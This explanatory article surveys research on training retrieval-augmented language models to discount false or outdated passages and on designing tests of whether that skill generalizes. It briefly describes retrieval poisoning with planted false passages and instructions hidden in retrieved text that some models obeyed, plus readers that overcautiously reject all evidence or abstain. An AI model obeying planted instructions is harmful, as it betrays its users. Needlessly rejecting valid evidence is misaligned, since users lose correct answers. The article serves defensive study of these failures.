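# Does training a language model to discount unreliable retrieved sources carry over to new conditions? How this is measured and what the tests show

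## What does a reader learn when it is trained to discount unreliable sources, and what would count as generalizing?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever fetches passages from a document collection or the web, and a language model, called the reader, takes the question and the passages and writes an answer. The reader also has parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training without any passage. This knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The passages supply information that the model never learned or that has changed since its training ended.

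Suppose a user asks for the capital of Kazakhstan and the retriever returns three passages. An encyclopedia entry gives Astana and places it on the Ishim River. A news report describes a vote in the parliament in Astana. The third passage is a copy of the encyclopedia entry in which somebody has replaced only the word "Astana" with "Shymkent", a city in the far south, so the entry now places Shymkent on the Ishim. Discounting that passage means giving it less weight in the answer because it seems unreliable, even though no label marks it that way.

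A reader could reach the right answer here in several ways. It could follow the majority of the passages, recall Astana from training and ignore all three passages, or reject the false passage because it misplaces the river, which flows nowhere near Shymkent. Training rewards each strategy equally because the answer is the same. The strategies can be told apart only on other questions, such as one about a town the model has never encountered, or one where the false passage is a fluent article with no misplaced river.

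Without special training, readers often follow false passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) took questions that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 answered correctly from memory and gave the models only false passages about them. GPT-4o then abandoned its correct answer in 56.8% of cases, and LLaMA-3.1 did so in 56.3%.

### Passages that can mislead

Retrieved passages can be irrelevant as well as false. For a question about Kazakhstan's capital, a passage might describe another country, or discuss Kazakhstan's wheat exports without mentioning the capital. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Does Robustness Live?* that irrelevance alone calls for two different behaviours. The reader should ignore the passages when nothing in them helps, and pick out the useful part when the answer is mixed with irrelevant material.

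Other passages are outdated. A 1995 article that gives Almaty as the capital was correct when it appeared, because the government didn't move until 1997. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this problem in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* with 321 time-sensitive questions, mixing relevant documents with irrelevant and outdated ones.

Some false passages are synthetic edits, which are true passages that a researcher has altered for a test, like the Shymkent entry. Others are machine-written falsehoods, which are whole accounts that a language model has composed around a wrong answer. In *FutureBench* (2026), a test of conflicts between passages and model knowledge, a model wrote 96.8% of the false passages directly as fluent accounts of a plausible wrong answer, and the rest came from changed numbers or swapped names. Pan and colleagues had two language models write fake news around the wrong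 options of multiple-choice news quizzes, in the style of a news article or a Twitter post.

Natural misinformation is text that people published for their own reasons and researchers later collected. *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines misinformation as any content that departs from factual accuracy, including rumours, fake news and misleading narratives. Collecting it takes human labour. For *Speaking at the Right Level* (2025), researchers gathered 3,872 Reddit posts on health topics, and annotators labelled 440 of them as health misinformation. Such a post may mislead by what it leaves out, without containing a wrong name that a reader could check against another passage.

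How much harm false and irrelevant passages do depends on what other passages the reader has. *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested a Llama model with three billion parameters that had not been trained to discount bad passages. The model received five passages per question and scored 43.8% on exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. When each passage had a 40% chance of being replaced, false replacements cut the score to 32.8% and irrelevant ones to 38.3%. When all five were replaced, irrelevant passages did more harm, cutting the score to 7.1%, compared with 9.0% for false ones. Both scores are far below the 26.5% that the model reached with no passages.

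Credibility-aware generation, the method of Pan and colleagues, labels each passage as high, medium or low credibility and trains the reader to use the labels, whereas a discounting reader has to work out reliability for itself. The label is the lower of two ratings, one for relevance (marked down for age) and one for the source. Machine-written fake news therefore has a low rating before the reader sees it, so a good score on the fake-news test doesn't show whether the reader would have discounted the article without the label.

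### How the training works

Researchers train a reader to discount unreliable sources in four main ways. All four use some record of which passages or answers are wrong during training, and the reader does not get that record at test time.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, added a detector to the reader, a one-layer classifier that predicts from the reader's internal encoding of each passage whether somebody has altered the text. They trained the detector jointly with question answering so that the encoding would carry information about tampering, which the part of the model that writes the answer could then use.

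Tu and colleagues used ordinary supervised training. They drew 20,000 questions from three public question sets and swapped in bad passages at rates from 20% to 100%. They then trained the reader on two tasks, classifying each passage as helpful, related but useless, irrelevant, or incorrect, and producing the right answer from the altered set of passages.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. *RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) took the pairs from the reader's own output. The reader answered each question once with retrieved passages and once without, and the paper kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right. It also added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. This term raises the probability the reader assigns to the retrieved text when the answer with passages was right, and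 lowers it when the answer from memory was right.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) scored an attempt −1 if it adopted a planted false or unsafe phrase, obeyed an instruction hidden in the passages, or skipped the search tool. A correct and complete answer without these faults scored +1 and anything else scored 0, so an answer that was merely wrong scored higher than one contaminated by the passages. Very long outputs also received a deduction.

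The gains were small. On 325 held-out questions, the share of answers that were both correct and uncontaminated rose from 22.5% to 25.5% when an automatic phrase matcher did the scoring in training, and to 26.5% when another language model did. Neither gain remained statistically significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for their nine planned comparisons, and they ran each training only once. Most failures were correct but contaminated answers. The untrained model answered 276 questions correctly but used a planted phrase in its reasoning or reply on 203 of them. The phrase matcher can count a false claim that the model only mentions while reasoning, so its adoption rate (72.6% before training) covers much more than false-answer adoption, the share of questions on which the model gives the false answer.

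Most of these objectives reward the reader's final answer, and *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) notes that a reward based only on the outcome does not show why an answer was right. The detector and the sorting task are more specific because they reward the judgement of each passage. But Hong's detector learns from labels that mark whether a passage was altered, which is not the same as whether it is false.

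### Five ways for the test to differ from the training

Data are out of distribution when they differ from the training data in an identifiable way. For a reader trained to discount unreliable sources, one such difference is subject domain. A reader trained on trivia may meet medical questions, where it recalls less and errors take other forms. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tests how heavily readers rely on their evidence, using edited passages for trivia and for medicine in both English and Chinese. The kind of falsehood can also change, from swapped names to fabricated articles or outdated claims.

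The source can vary independently of the claim, since the same false sentence can appear in a newspaper, on a forum or in a tweet. *Speaking at the Right Level* uses 789 misinformation tweets alongside its Reddit posts because the platform and writing style differ. *SafeSearch* (2025), a set of attacks on search agents, also distinguishes unreliable websites from unreliable search results. A sponsored page, for example, can be accurate and still reach the top of the list because somebody paid for it. A reader can therefore learn to doubt certain sites without learning anything about manipulated rankings.

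Training and test conditions can also differ in the share of false passages and in their position. Tu and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of bad passage at the same rates, so their results don't measure the effect of such a shift. Position can matter a good deal. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used 1,834 preference pairs built from swapped-name questions to train a model that reads both text and images. The test gave the model conflicting evidence, one piece in text and the other in an image. Before training, the model favoured the text by 69 points when the two were shown in one order and the image by 68 points in the other. Training reduced reliance on the image in one order and increased reliance on the text in the other. This result may not hold for models that read only text, but it is a reason to vary the position of the false passage in tests.

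Finally, the false text in the test may have been written by a different model from the one used for training. Hong and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to write the training passages and GPT-4 to write the test passages. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) also used different models, Qwen-3-32B for training and GPT-4o for testing, though they altered the questions rather than the passages. In *RbFT*, a single Llama model wrote the false passages and was also one of the two readers that Tu and colleagues trained.

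A reader generalizes along one of these five lines to the extent that its improvement from training carries over to the new condition. The natural measure is retained gain, which is the improvement on the new condition divided by the improvement on the condition trained for. Suppose, with invented figures, that training lifts accuracy from 40% to 60% on swapped names and from 40% to 45% on fabricated articles. The reader has then retained a quarter of its gain. This ratio doesn't show what produced the improvement, which is a serious limitation because some shortcuts carry over too.

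### Three shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right behaviour on the training data but not in general. For a reader trained to discount unreliable sources, the most obvious shortcut is traces of the editing, such as Shymkent on the Ishim. Hong and colleagues found that the new name clashed with the surrounding text in 27.5% of the swapped-name passages they examined. A reader can learn to reject names that do not fit their sentences and score well without judging what is true.

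Better editing shrinks this cue but does not remove it. For *RAG-Stress*, six annotators checked 1,000 edited passages and found that 88.1% met all four criteria: the passage supports the wrong answer, keeps the relation in question, reads fluently and does not leak the right answer. About one edit in eight therefore had a flaw that a person could see, and a network may also pick up patterns of wording that people would miss. *FutureBench* goes further by having one model write a true, a false and an uninformative passage for every question, all in a news style and matched in length, so that neither length nor machine authorship distinguishes the false one.

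Relying on parametric knowledge is a subtler shortcut because it is often the right thing to do. A reader using this shortcut follows its memory whenever memory and passage disagree, and uses the passage when it recalls nothing. Yan and colleagues' training set rewards something close to this. It contains questions where memory was right and retrieval wrong, and questions where the reverse was true, so a reader that follows its memory when it is confident, and the passages otherwise, would do well on both.

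*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) explicitly trains a model to fall back on its own knowledge. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, samples an answer without passages and, if that answer is correct, rewards the model for keeping to it when shown misleading passages. On one set of adversarial passages, the trained model scored 37.3%, against 8.1% for ordinary prompting with the passages and 25.8% for prompting with the question alone. The training also rewards better answers from memory, so the model could score above 25.8% without being able to recognize a bad passage. To avoid overcorrection, such as rejecting a newer passage that correctly reports a country's change of capital, the method gives the passages an advantage when both answers are correct.

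Training can also make a reader rely more on its memory unintentionally. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier work by Goyal and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on answers it already knew made it rely more on parametric knowledge. *ChipLingo* (2026) reports that a chip-design model tended to ignore retrieved documents after training on the subject, so much that it could be less accurate with correct passages than with none.

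The results of Tu and colleagues show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart from a reader's outputs alone. With all five passages falsified, their trained Llama reader scored 33.8%, compared with 26.5% for the untrained model with no passages. The trained reader had no true passage to prefer, so it must have drawn on memory or on something left in the falsified text. It scored 28.2% with five irrelevant passages, which is a rough estimate of what it could do from memory alone. The extra 5.6 points may come from surrounding details that help the reader recall the right answer, which is close to what Tu and colleagues suggest, or from traces of the correct answer that the rewriting missed. The same gap for the Qwen reader is 3.7 points.

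The remaining shortcut is to distrust all passages, including true ones. The reader then answers from memory or abstains, meaning it declines to answer or replies that the evidence does not settle the question. Abstaining at the right times is a separate problem. Some models already distrust most passages before this training. In a pilot with unsafe material mixed into the search results, Chen and colleagues found that the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 rejected all the results in 55% of cases and picked out the useful part in only 30%. The nine-billion-parameter version rejected all the results in 70% of cases and picked out the useful part in only 20%. With outdated or badly formatted material, both models picked out the useful part every time.

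Training that rewards only resistance can push a model further in this direction. For this reason, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), which studies dialogues where a user argues for a right or a wrong answer, uses two versions of its preference data. One rewards the model for resisting misinformation, and the other also rewards it for accepting a correct argument.

The table lists what follows from each shortcut, with real discounting in the last row for comparison. Clean retrieval means that none of the retrieved passages is false, and closed-book accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly without any passages.

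| What the reader has learned | New falsehoods | Facts the model does not know | Clean retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To spot traces of editing | Gain disappears where the new text lacks the familiar traces | Gain holds as long as the traces are present | Hardly any cost, except on true text that is clumsily written |
| To fall back on parametric knowledge | Gain holds for every kind of falsehood, on facts the model knows | No gain; the reader adopts the false answer as before | Errors where memory is wrong or out of date |
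| To distrust all passages | False-answer adoption falls for every kind | Few false answers and few right ones, even beside a true passage | Accuracy sinks towards closed-book accuracy, or the reader abstains |
| To discount unreliable passages | Much of the gain holds | Gain holds where other passages or the source give grounds to choose | Little or no cost |

On facts the model can recall, falling back on memory and discounting false passages look alike in the column for new falsehoods. A test made of well-known facts could therefore show a retained gain close to 1 for a reader that never weighs one passage against another. Changing the question set can also distort the comparison. In the samples that Hong and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 with no passages correctly answered 64.1% of the TriviaQA questions and 32.0% of those from Natural Questions, so a reader trained to rely on its memory would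 be able to answer about twice as many questions that way on TriviaQA, whatever it had learned about false text.

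## How should a test be built so that a gain on unfamiliar data means something?

Two accuracy figures therefore cannot show that a skill has carried over. The test also has to record how the same model behaved before training, how it behaves when the passages are reliable or useless, and what it does instead when it stops giving false answers.

### Comparing the reader with itself

A test should compare the same model before and after training, on the same questions with the same passages. Comparing a trained model with a different model mixes the effect of training with differences that already existed, which can be very large. Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured such differences in *RAGStress*, a separate benchmark from *RAG-Stress*, using 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. With no passages, Qwen3-32B answered 83.1% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6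 answered 78.6%. When the passages stated a wrong option as fact, Qwen3-32B fell to about 30% and Opus only to about 75%. Someone who trained Opus to discount false passages and then compared it with Qwen without that training would wrongly credit the training with this existing gap of about 45 points.

Another control is the same model trained on the same questions in the ordinary way, because extra practice at answering questions may change how a reader treats its passages. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) included this control in *EchoSpec*, which studies search agents, readers that write their own search queries. The agents can write up to four queries per question, and each query returns three passages. The researchers add short passages to the collection that assert a false answer, paraphrased up to eight times, and call these copies echoes. The true passage stays in the collection.

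With eight echoes present, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on 58.8% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly. After training on the same questions with a plain reward for right answers, it switched on 67.7%. The full method, which trains the agent to keep searching until it finds the original evidence and penalizes wrong answers, lowered the rate to 28.9%. Since training with the plain reward raised the rate, the improvement must come from what the full method adds.

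The models also have to be tested under the same conditions. The fully trained agent used a search tool that hid passages it had already seen, and the untrained model did not. Yang, Zeng and Li therefore tested both models with and without the tool. The untrained model remained at 60.1% with the tool, and the trained agent still achieved 31.6% without it, so the tool explains little of the difference.

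### One shift at a time, then several

If a test changes the subject, the kind of falsehood and the writer of the false text at once, researchers cannot tell which change caused a low score. Each change therefore needs its own test, with everything else kept as close to the training conditions as possible.

Holding out a kind of falsehood requires retraining the model without it. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* trained a model that ranks passages before the reader receives them, using questions altered in three ways. It then trained three more versions, each without one kind of alteration, and repeated the remaining examples to keep the training set the same size. Otherwise, a drop in score could reflect less training instead of the missing kind of example. The version trained without false-premise questions scored 45.4% on them, compared with 50.2% for the version trained on all three kinds.

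Tests of combined shifts come after tests of single shifts, since a deployed reader will meet several changes at once. If a reader retains 0.8 of its gain on new subjects and 0.8 on new falsehoods, it would retain about 0.64 when both change, provided the two losses are independent. A measured value near 0.2 would mean that the reader handles unfamiliar falsehoods only in subjects it knows from training, which neither single test could reveal.

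### Five conditions for every question

A test of each shift needs a set of conditions that all use the same questions. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has separate tests for random passages, fluent passages with a swapped name, and passages that contain the right answer. These tests use different question sets, so a difference between two of them may come from the questions. *RAGStress* uses the same 700 questions in all 15 conditions. Yang, Ma and Du put every version of every passage into one index, label each version, and filter each search to the version under test.

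In the **closed-book** condition, the reader gets no passages. If its score rises after training, the reader has learned facts or become better at recalling them, and its scores in the other conditions will then rise for reasons unrelated to discounting. The closed-book score is also the minimum the reader should reach on the contaminated tests. In *RAGStress*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% without passages and about 27% with factually corrupted ones, so it would have done better to ignore them.

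The **clean retrieval** condition measures how much the training harms performance when the sources are reliable, provided that the questions are hard enough to reveal a loss. All five models in *RAGStress* scored between 98.6% and 100% in this condition, even though their closed-book scores ranged from 42.3% to 86.7%. A language model had written each passage from the test question and included the right answer, so the tested models had little to do beyond copying it. A model that had become too suspicious might still copy such an explicit answer but fail on real passages, where it has to combine several statements.

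In the **irrelevant-only** condition, no passage helps and none states a false answer, so a model that discounts sensibly should score close to its closed-book accuracy. This gives a check on the test itself, which *RAGStress* fails. Yang, Ma and Du replaced the content of passages with filler meant to be related but uninformative, and found that accuracy fell by at most five points, averaged over three strengths of corruption. But Llama scored between 89.1% and 96.7% with the filler, about twice its closed-book score, so the filler must often have revealed the answer. The small drop is therefore weak evidence for their suggestion that models discard off-topic text easily.

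**Familiar falsehood.** The questions are new, but the false passages are of the kind the reader model saw in training. Training should work best here, and the result is the denominator of the retained gain.

A test of a new kind of falsehood should change only the kind of falsehood. The number and positions of the false passages should stay the same as in the familiar condition, because both affect the score on their own. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) tests a fine-tuned reader on correct, contradictory, irrelevant and partly relevant passages. It takes the first five passages supplied with each benchmark question and keeps their original order, so the trained and untrained readers receive the same input.

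A test should include two kinds of contaminated condition, one with only false passages and one with a true passage among them, because results can differ greatly between the two. When Yang, Ma and Du searched their whole index without a filter, about 79% of the retrieved passages were corrupted, yet Qwen3-32B answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. That figure overstates how well the model resists falsehood, since half of the corruption types were mild and mostly left the right answer in place. Even so, it shows why a result on a mixed collection should not be treated as the worst case.

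### Three scores, kept apart

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model goes wrong. A model that stops adopting false answers from its sources may instead answer correctly, abstain, or make a different mistake, and these outcomes differ in value to a user. A test should therefore report false-answer adoption and abstention separately from accuracy.

A test should report accuracy and abstention as well as how often a model adopts the false answer. In Yang, Zeng and Li's comparison, MADAM-RAG, a method in which several model instances debate the retrieved passages, switched to the false answer on only 7.4% of questions when the collection contained one echo, compared with 14.3% for their own trained agent and 41.9% for the plain model. But MADAM-RAG abstained on 76% of the questions when there were no echoes, and it got 2.8% right when there were eight.

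It also matters which questions the adoption rate counts. Yang, Zeng and Li include only those that a model answers correctly without echoes, which makes sense because only correct answers can be lost. But their questions are hard. Of the 507 test questions whose false claims came from the same language model as in training, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered about 84 (16.6%) correctly, so its adoption rate of 57.1% represents 48 questions. The trained agent answered more questions correctly, so its rate is based on a larger and different set. Also reporting adoption over all the questions would remove this mismatch.

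### Retained gain, worked through

The formula for retained gain uses four accuracy scores:

retained gain = (trained − untrained accuracy on the new condition) ÷ (trained − untrained accuracy on the familiar condition)

The figures in this table are invented. Each cell gives the percentage of questions before and after training, and the columns of each row add up to 100.

| Condition | Correct | False answer adopted | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
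|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 35 → 35 | – | 20 → 25 | 45 → 40 |
| Clean retrieval | 80 → 77 | – | 5 → 10 | 15 → 13 |
| Irrelevant-only | 33 → 34 | – | 20 → 30 | 47 → 36 |
| Familiar falsehood | 40 → 55 | 45 → 20 | 5 → 15 | 10 → 10 |
| New falsehood | 40 → 45 | 45 → 30 | 5 → 15 | 10 → 10 |

Training raised accuracy by 15 points on the familiar falsehood and by 5 points on the new one, so the retained gain is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. The flat closed-book score indicates that the reader did not simply learn more facts. Training also lowered accuracy on clean retrieval by three points. The ratio doesn't include this loss, so the two have to be reported together.

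Skill seems to carry over better in the adoption column, where false answers fell by 25 points on the familiar falsehood and by 15 on the new one, a ratio of 0.6. But on the new falsehood, ten of those 15 points became abstentions and only five became right answers. Whether the reader kept a third of its skill or more than half depends on how much an abstention is worth to the person asking.

*EchoSpec* reports enough data to calculate the retained gain, the share of an improvement that carries over to false claims by an unfamiliar writer. Qwen3-32B wrote the false claims for training and for one test set, and Phi-4, a model from a different family, wrote them for another test set of 607 questions. With eight echoes, accuracy rose from 4.3% to 17.9% on Qwen's claims and from 6.8% to 15.4% on Phi-4's, a retained gain of 0.63. The adoption rate fell from 57.1% to 19.0% on Qwen's claims and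 from 60.5% to 38.8% on Phi-4's, so the retained share of that reduction was 0.57.

The ratio on adoption falls from 0.90 with one echo of the false text to 0.50 with three, so any report of a retained gain should state how much false text the test included. The two test sets also contain different questions, although both draw on the same two public collections. A tighter design would have both models write false claims for the same questions. Because the agent chooses its own searches, its results depend on how well it finds evidence as well as how well it weighs it. A reader given fixed passages only has to weigh the evidence.

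### When the ratio misleads

A small denominator makes the ratio unstable. This also affects research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) uses a ratio called performance gap recovered, which divides the strong model's improvement over its weak teacher by the improvement that training on correct answers would have given. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% on one task and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 19.6%. The denominator was therefore 8.2 points, so each point of accuracy changed the ratio by about 12 percentage points. Variants of the method scored between 12.0% and 21.8%, which gave ratios from 7% to 127%.

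Retained gain is meaningful only when the familiar gain is positive and well above the noise. A reader that loses five points on both the familiar and the new falsehood has a retained gain of 1, which looks like perfect transfer even though the reader got worse on both. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* deals with the same problem by treating its ratio as invalid when the weak model beats the strong one.

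A ceiling distorts the ratio in the other direction. In *RAGStress*, Qwen3-32B scored about 30% on passages with a false answer and about 92.5% on passages with a mistyped number. If training raised the first score by 30 points, the second could rise by at most 7.5, so the retained gain could not exceed 0.25 even with a perfect score on mistyped numbers. The simplest fix is to choose conditions on which the untrained reader scores about the same, as the invented reader does with 40% on both falsehoods. Either way, a paper should report all four accuracy scores so that anyone can see whether a ceiling limited the gain.

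Some conditions leave little room for training to help, and the starting score doesn't show which ones. The new falsehoods may be so well made, for example, that no reader could do much better. A reference model trained directly on the new condition can show whether there is room to improve. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses such references for reward models, which score the answers of other models. Its best method ended up an average of 5.45 points behind a model trained on correct labels from the new domain. The change of domain caused almost all of that gap. The method's weaker labels accounted for only 0.23 points, so a model trained on correct labels from the old domain would have been nearly as far behind.

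Suppose that training the invented reader directly on the new falsehood would raise its accuracy from 40% to 47%. The original training has then achieved five of those seven points. The retained gain is still one third, but it reflects how hard the new falsehood is to resist more than a failure of the skill to carry over.

### How the training data leak into the test

Leakage occurs when something from training reaches the test and makes it easier than it should be. If training and test share questions, a reader can memorize the answers and ignore the passages. Two different questions may also rest on the same encyclopedia paragraph, and a reader that saw the true paragraph in training can recognize an altered copy later. Comparing question lists won't detect this, so researchers also have to compare the passages. If the same websites supply text for both training and test, the reader can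 learn the names of the bad ones. Only a source-disjoint split, in which no website appears in both, prevents this.

Of the ways a test can mislead, sharing a text generator between training and test data is the most specific to this subject. One language model often writes all the false passages, and the model reading them may learn its habits of phrasing. In *RAGStress*, Claude 3 Haiku wrote every corrupted document, and two of the five models tested also belong to the Claude family. Yang, Ma and Du acknowledge that the results may reflect traits particular to the generator and leave a test with a different one to future work.

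*Beyond Semantic Relevance* partly addresses this problem by using Qwen3-32B to alter the training questions and GPT-4o to alter the test questions. A ranking model that had learned Qwen's phrasing would therefore get less help from it at test time. Both models followed the same rules, including a ban on words such as "actually" and "despite" that would give away a false premise. On the 3,610 altered test questions, the paper's system answered 52.6% correctly, compared with 48.0% for a ranker trained on the same altered data with a simpler objective.

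Only the model that writes the alterations changes between training and testing. Both models worked from questions in the Natural Questions collection and produced the same three kinds of alteration: a wrong name as a background assumption, a false claim about the topic, and an unrelated sentence added at the end. The result is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of mistaken belief. The retained gain also can't be calculated, because the test set has no questions altered by Qwen to provide the familiar score. The experiment trains the ranker, so it doesn't test the reader's own ability to discount a passage.

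Even when the writer changes, the false text may still share a detectable pattern. To check for one, Yang, Zeng and Li used the same wording for true and false claims, swapping only the answer, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the words they contain. Given a random true claim and a random false one, it ranked them correctly 60% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the rest of the wording was identical, the cue is presumably in the answers themselves. This check takes little effort, and any test of discounting could include it.

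### SelectBench: a careful test with a small gain

The reinforcement-learning study by Chen and colleagues takes most of these precautions, and also shows how little a modest gain can prove. Its data set, SelectBench, has 1,300 training examples built from questions that require several facts. Half come from HotpotQA and a quarter each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The researchers kept the supporting evidence for every question and mixed in low-quality text, such as a wrong summary that resembles an answer, a similar but wrong name, outdated information, text meant to provoke a needless refusal, or an instruction hidden in the passage. The search tool returned the same prepared text whatever the model searched for, so differences in searching could not affect the result.

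The reward uses each example's lists of acceptable answers and forbidden phrases. The phrase matcher treats a forbidden phrase as rejected by the response if a negating word occurs in the four words before it, or if a word like "false" or "unsafe" follows closely. The length penalty starts at 768 tokens (a token is roughly a word or less) and reaches a full point at 1,024. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, made eight attempts per question and was trained for 130 updates.

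In their leakage audit, Chen and colleagues rejected 646 candidate examples, including 377 whose evidence matched passages in the test and 58 that were duplicate training questions. They also searched for near-duplicates by comparing runs of three consecutive words and found none above 90% overlap, though a fairly close paraphrase could fall below that threshold. The test still influenced the training, because counts of the failure types on an earlier version helped them choose which kinds of bad text to include. No test question reached the model this way, but the training targeted the weaknesses that the test measures.

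A fault also turned up in the test after training had finished. The program that built it sometimes put a sentence that did not support the answer where the trusted evidence should have been, so a model could have lost marks for correctly rejecting that sentence. Chen and colleagues replaced the evidence in 233 of the 325 examples with the correct supporting facts from HotpotQA's official files. They left the questions, answers and planted text unchanged, did not retrain the models, and discarded all scores from the old version.

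The untrained model gave correct and uncontaminated answers, a measure called strict success, on 73 of 325 questions. The model trained with the phrase matcher did so on 83 (up three points) and the model trained with the language-model judge on 86 (up four points), so the gain is only a handful of questions. Training did not reduce obedience to hidden instructions, which occurred in 14 of 275 cases for the untrained model, 18 for the phrase-matcher model and 16 for the judge model.

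#### The paired test

Because all the models answered the same questions, Chen and colleagues could compare them question by question. For the model trained with the language-model judge, 21 questions changed from failure to success and eight from success to failure. The outcome didn't change on the other 296 questions, so they don't help show which model is better. If training had no effect, each of the 29 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 8 would occur about 2.4% of the time. The split for the phrase matcher was 20 to 10, and one at least that uneven would occur about 9.9% of the time. This method is McNemar's test, and the percentages are its p-values. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%.

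The conventional 5% threshold applies to a single comparison, and Chen and colleagues had planned nine, covering strict success, use of planted phrases and obedience to hidden instructions for each of three pairs of models. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, at least one of the nine would still fall below 5% about 37% of the time. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. This raises the 2.4% to 21.7% and the 9.9%, third in order, to 69.1%, so neither gain can be distinguished from luck. The same proportions on a test of about 550 questions would have remained significant after the correction, so the failure reflects the size of the test as much as the training.

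The paired test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the training. A second run from a different random start could produce a better or worse model, and Chen and colleagues ran each variant once. Yang, Zeng and Li ran their method three times on Qwen2.5-7B, and its adoption rate with eight echoes varied by about 4.5 points either way. The studies differ in model, measure and training, but a gain of three or four points would be hard to distinguish from variation that large.

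#### What stayed the same

Chen and colleagues also checked whether training with the language-model judge had reduced the model's general ability. On the 14,042 MMLU questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 67.70% both before and after training. On 7,080 clean HotpotQA questions that were not in the test, exact match stayed at 60.03% with the passages and went from 18.01% to 17.98% without them. The nearly unchanged score without passages is evidence that training had not taught the model the kind of facts HotpotQA asks about.

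One difference was statistically significant, a 0.21-point rise in MMLU accuracy without worked examples (p = 0.01). MMLU has 14,042 questions, enough to detect a change that small, whereas even a four-point change is not detectable on 325 questions. The tests found no harm elsewhere, but this is weak reassurance because the training changed the outcome on only 29 of the 325 contaminated questions. A method that changed the model more might well do more harm.

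These results come from new questions with familiar kinds of contamination, so they supply only the denominator of retained gain. The 95% interval for the four-point gain runs from 0.92 to 7.38 points, before any correction for multiple comparisons. If the same model gained two points on a new kind of falsehood, its retained gain could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.2, even if the two-point gain were known exactly.

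Measuring larger gains also requires a large test. Suppose the invented reader answered 1,000 questions in each condition. Training corrected 200 answers and spoiled 50 on the familiar falsehood, and corrected 130 and spoiled 80 on the new one. The retained gain is still one third (50 of 150), but its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.53. With 325 questions in each condition, the interval would run from about zero to 0.7.

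## Does the skill extend to kinds of falsehood the reader was not trained on?

The small gain on SelectBench came on kinds of bad text that the model had already seen in training. A deployed reader will encounter other kinds, and whether its skill extends to them is still mostly unknown. The closest test on a trained retrieval reader dates from 2023 and used a model that is tiny by current standards. The researchers concluded that a reader has to train on each kind of falsehood it is meant to handle. A controlled experiment outside retrieval showed that training on one kind of edit can even leave a model less accurate on other kinds than if it had never seen an edited example.

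### A detector trained on swapped names

In the 2023 test, Hong and colleagues added a detector of altered passages to Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a reader with 220 million parameters. FiD encodes each passage separately, together with the question, and then writes an answer from all the encodings at once. Because the detector receives one encoding at a time, it can't detect that a passage conflicts with the others, and has to rely on the passage's wording and whatever the reader learned about the subject in training. Current readers take in all the passages as one text and can compare them, so they may well generalize differently.

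Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

The question-answering loss, L_qa, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. The binary cross-entropy loss, L_bce, scores the detector on each passage. If p is the detector's probability that somebody altered the passage, the cost is −log p for an altered passage and −log(1 − p) for an original, averaged over all the passages. Most passages are originals, so a detector could keep this cost fairly low by calling nearly everything original. The contrastive loss works against that:

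L_contra = −log [ Σ exp(p) over altered passages ÷ Σ exp(p) over all passages ]

Both sums run over the passages for one question, and the loss falls as the altered passages score higher relative to the originals. On 256 development questions, accuracy averaged over three levels of contamination was 38.2% without a detector, 43.0% with the first two losses and 44.3% with all three. The gain from adding the contrastive loss is about three questions, which is weak evidence that it helps.

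Hong and colleagues made false passages with a procedure that Longpre and colleagues published in 2021. A program finds the answer in a passage and replaces it with a random substitute of the same type (person, organization, place, date or number). The results can be so absurd that a reader would doubt them without knowing the subject. For example, one question from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, asks when the Buffalo Bills last won their division. The program replaced "1995" with another date expression, so the passage described the "between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season".

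The program can alter only passages that contain the answer, which are about half of the five passages per question. When it alters 35% of all passages, roughly three quarters of those that contained the right answer now contain a wrong one. The table shows exact-match accuracy on 1,830 test questions.

| Passages altered | Without detector | With detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.2% | −0.1 |
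| 15% | 47.7% | 51.8% | +4.1 |
| 25% | 40.0% | 45.6% | +5.6 |
| 35% | 30.6% | 36.4% | +5.8 |

The detector recovers a modest part of the loss caused by the false passages. At 35%, the reader loses 32.7 points without the detector and 26.8 with it. FiD answers only 14.7% of these questions without any passages, so even the worst condition is better than no retrieval.

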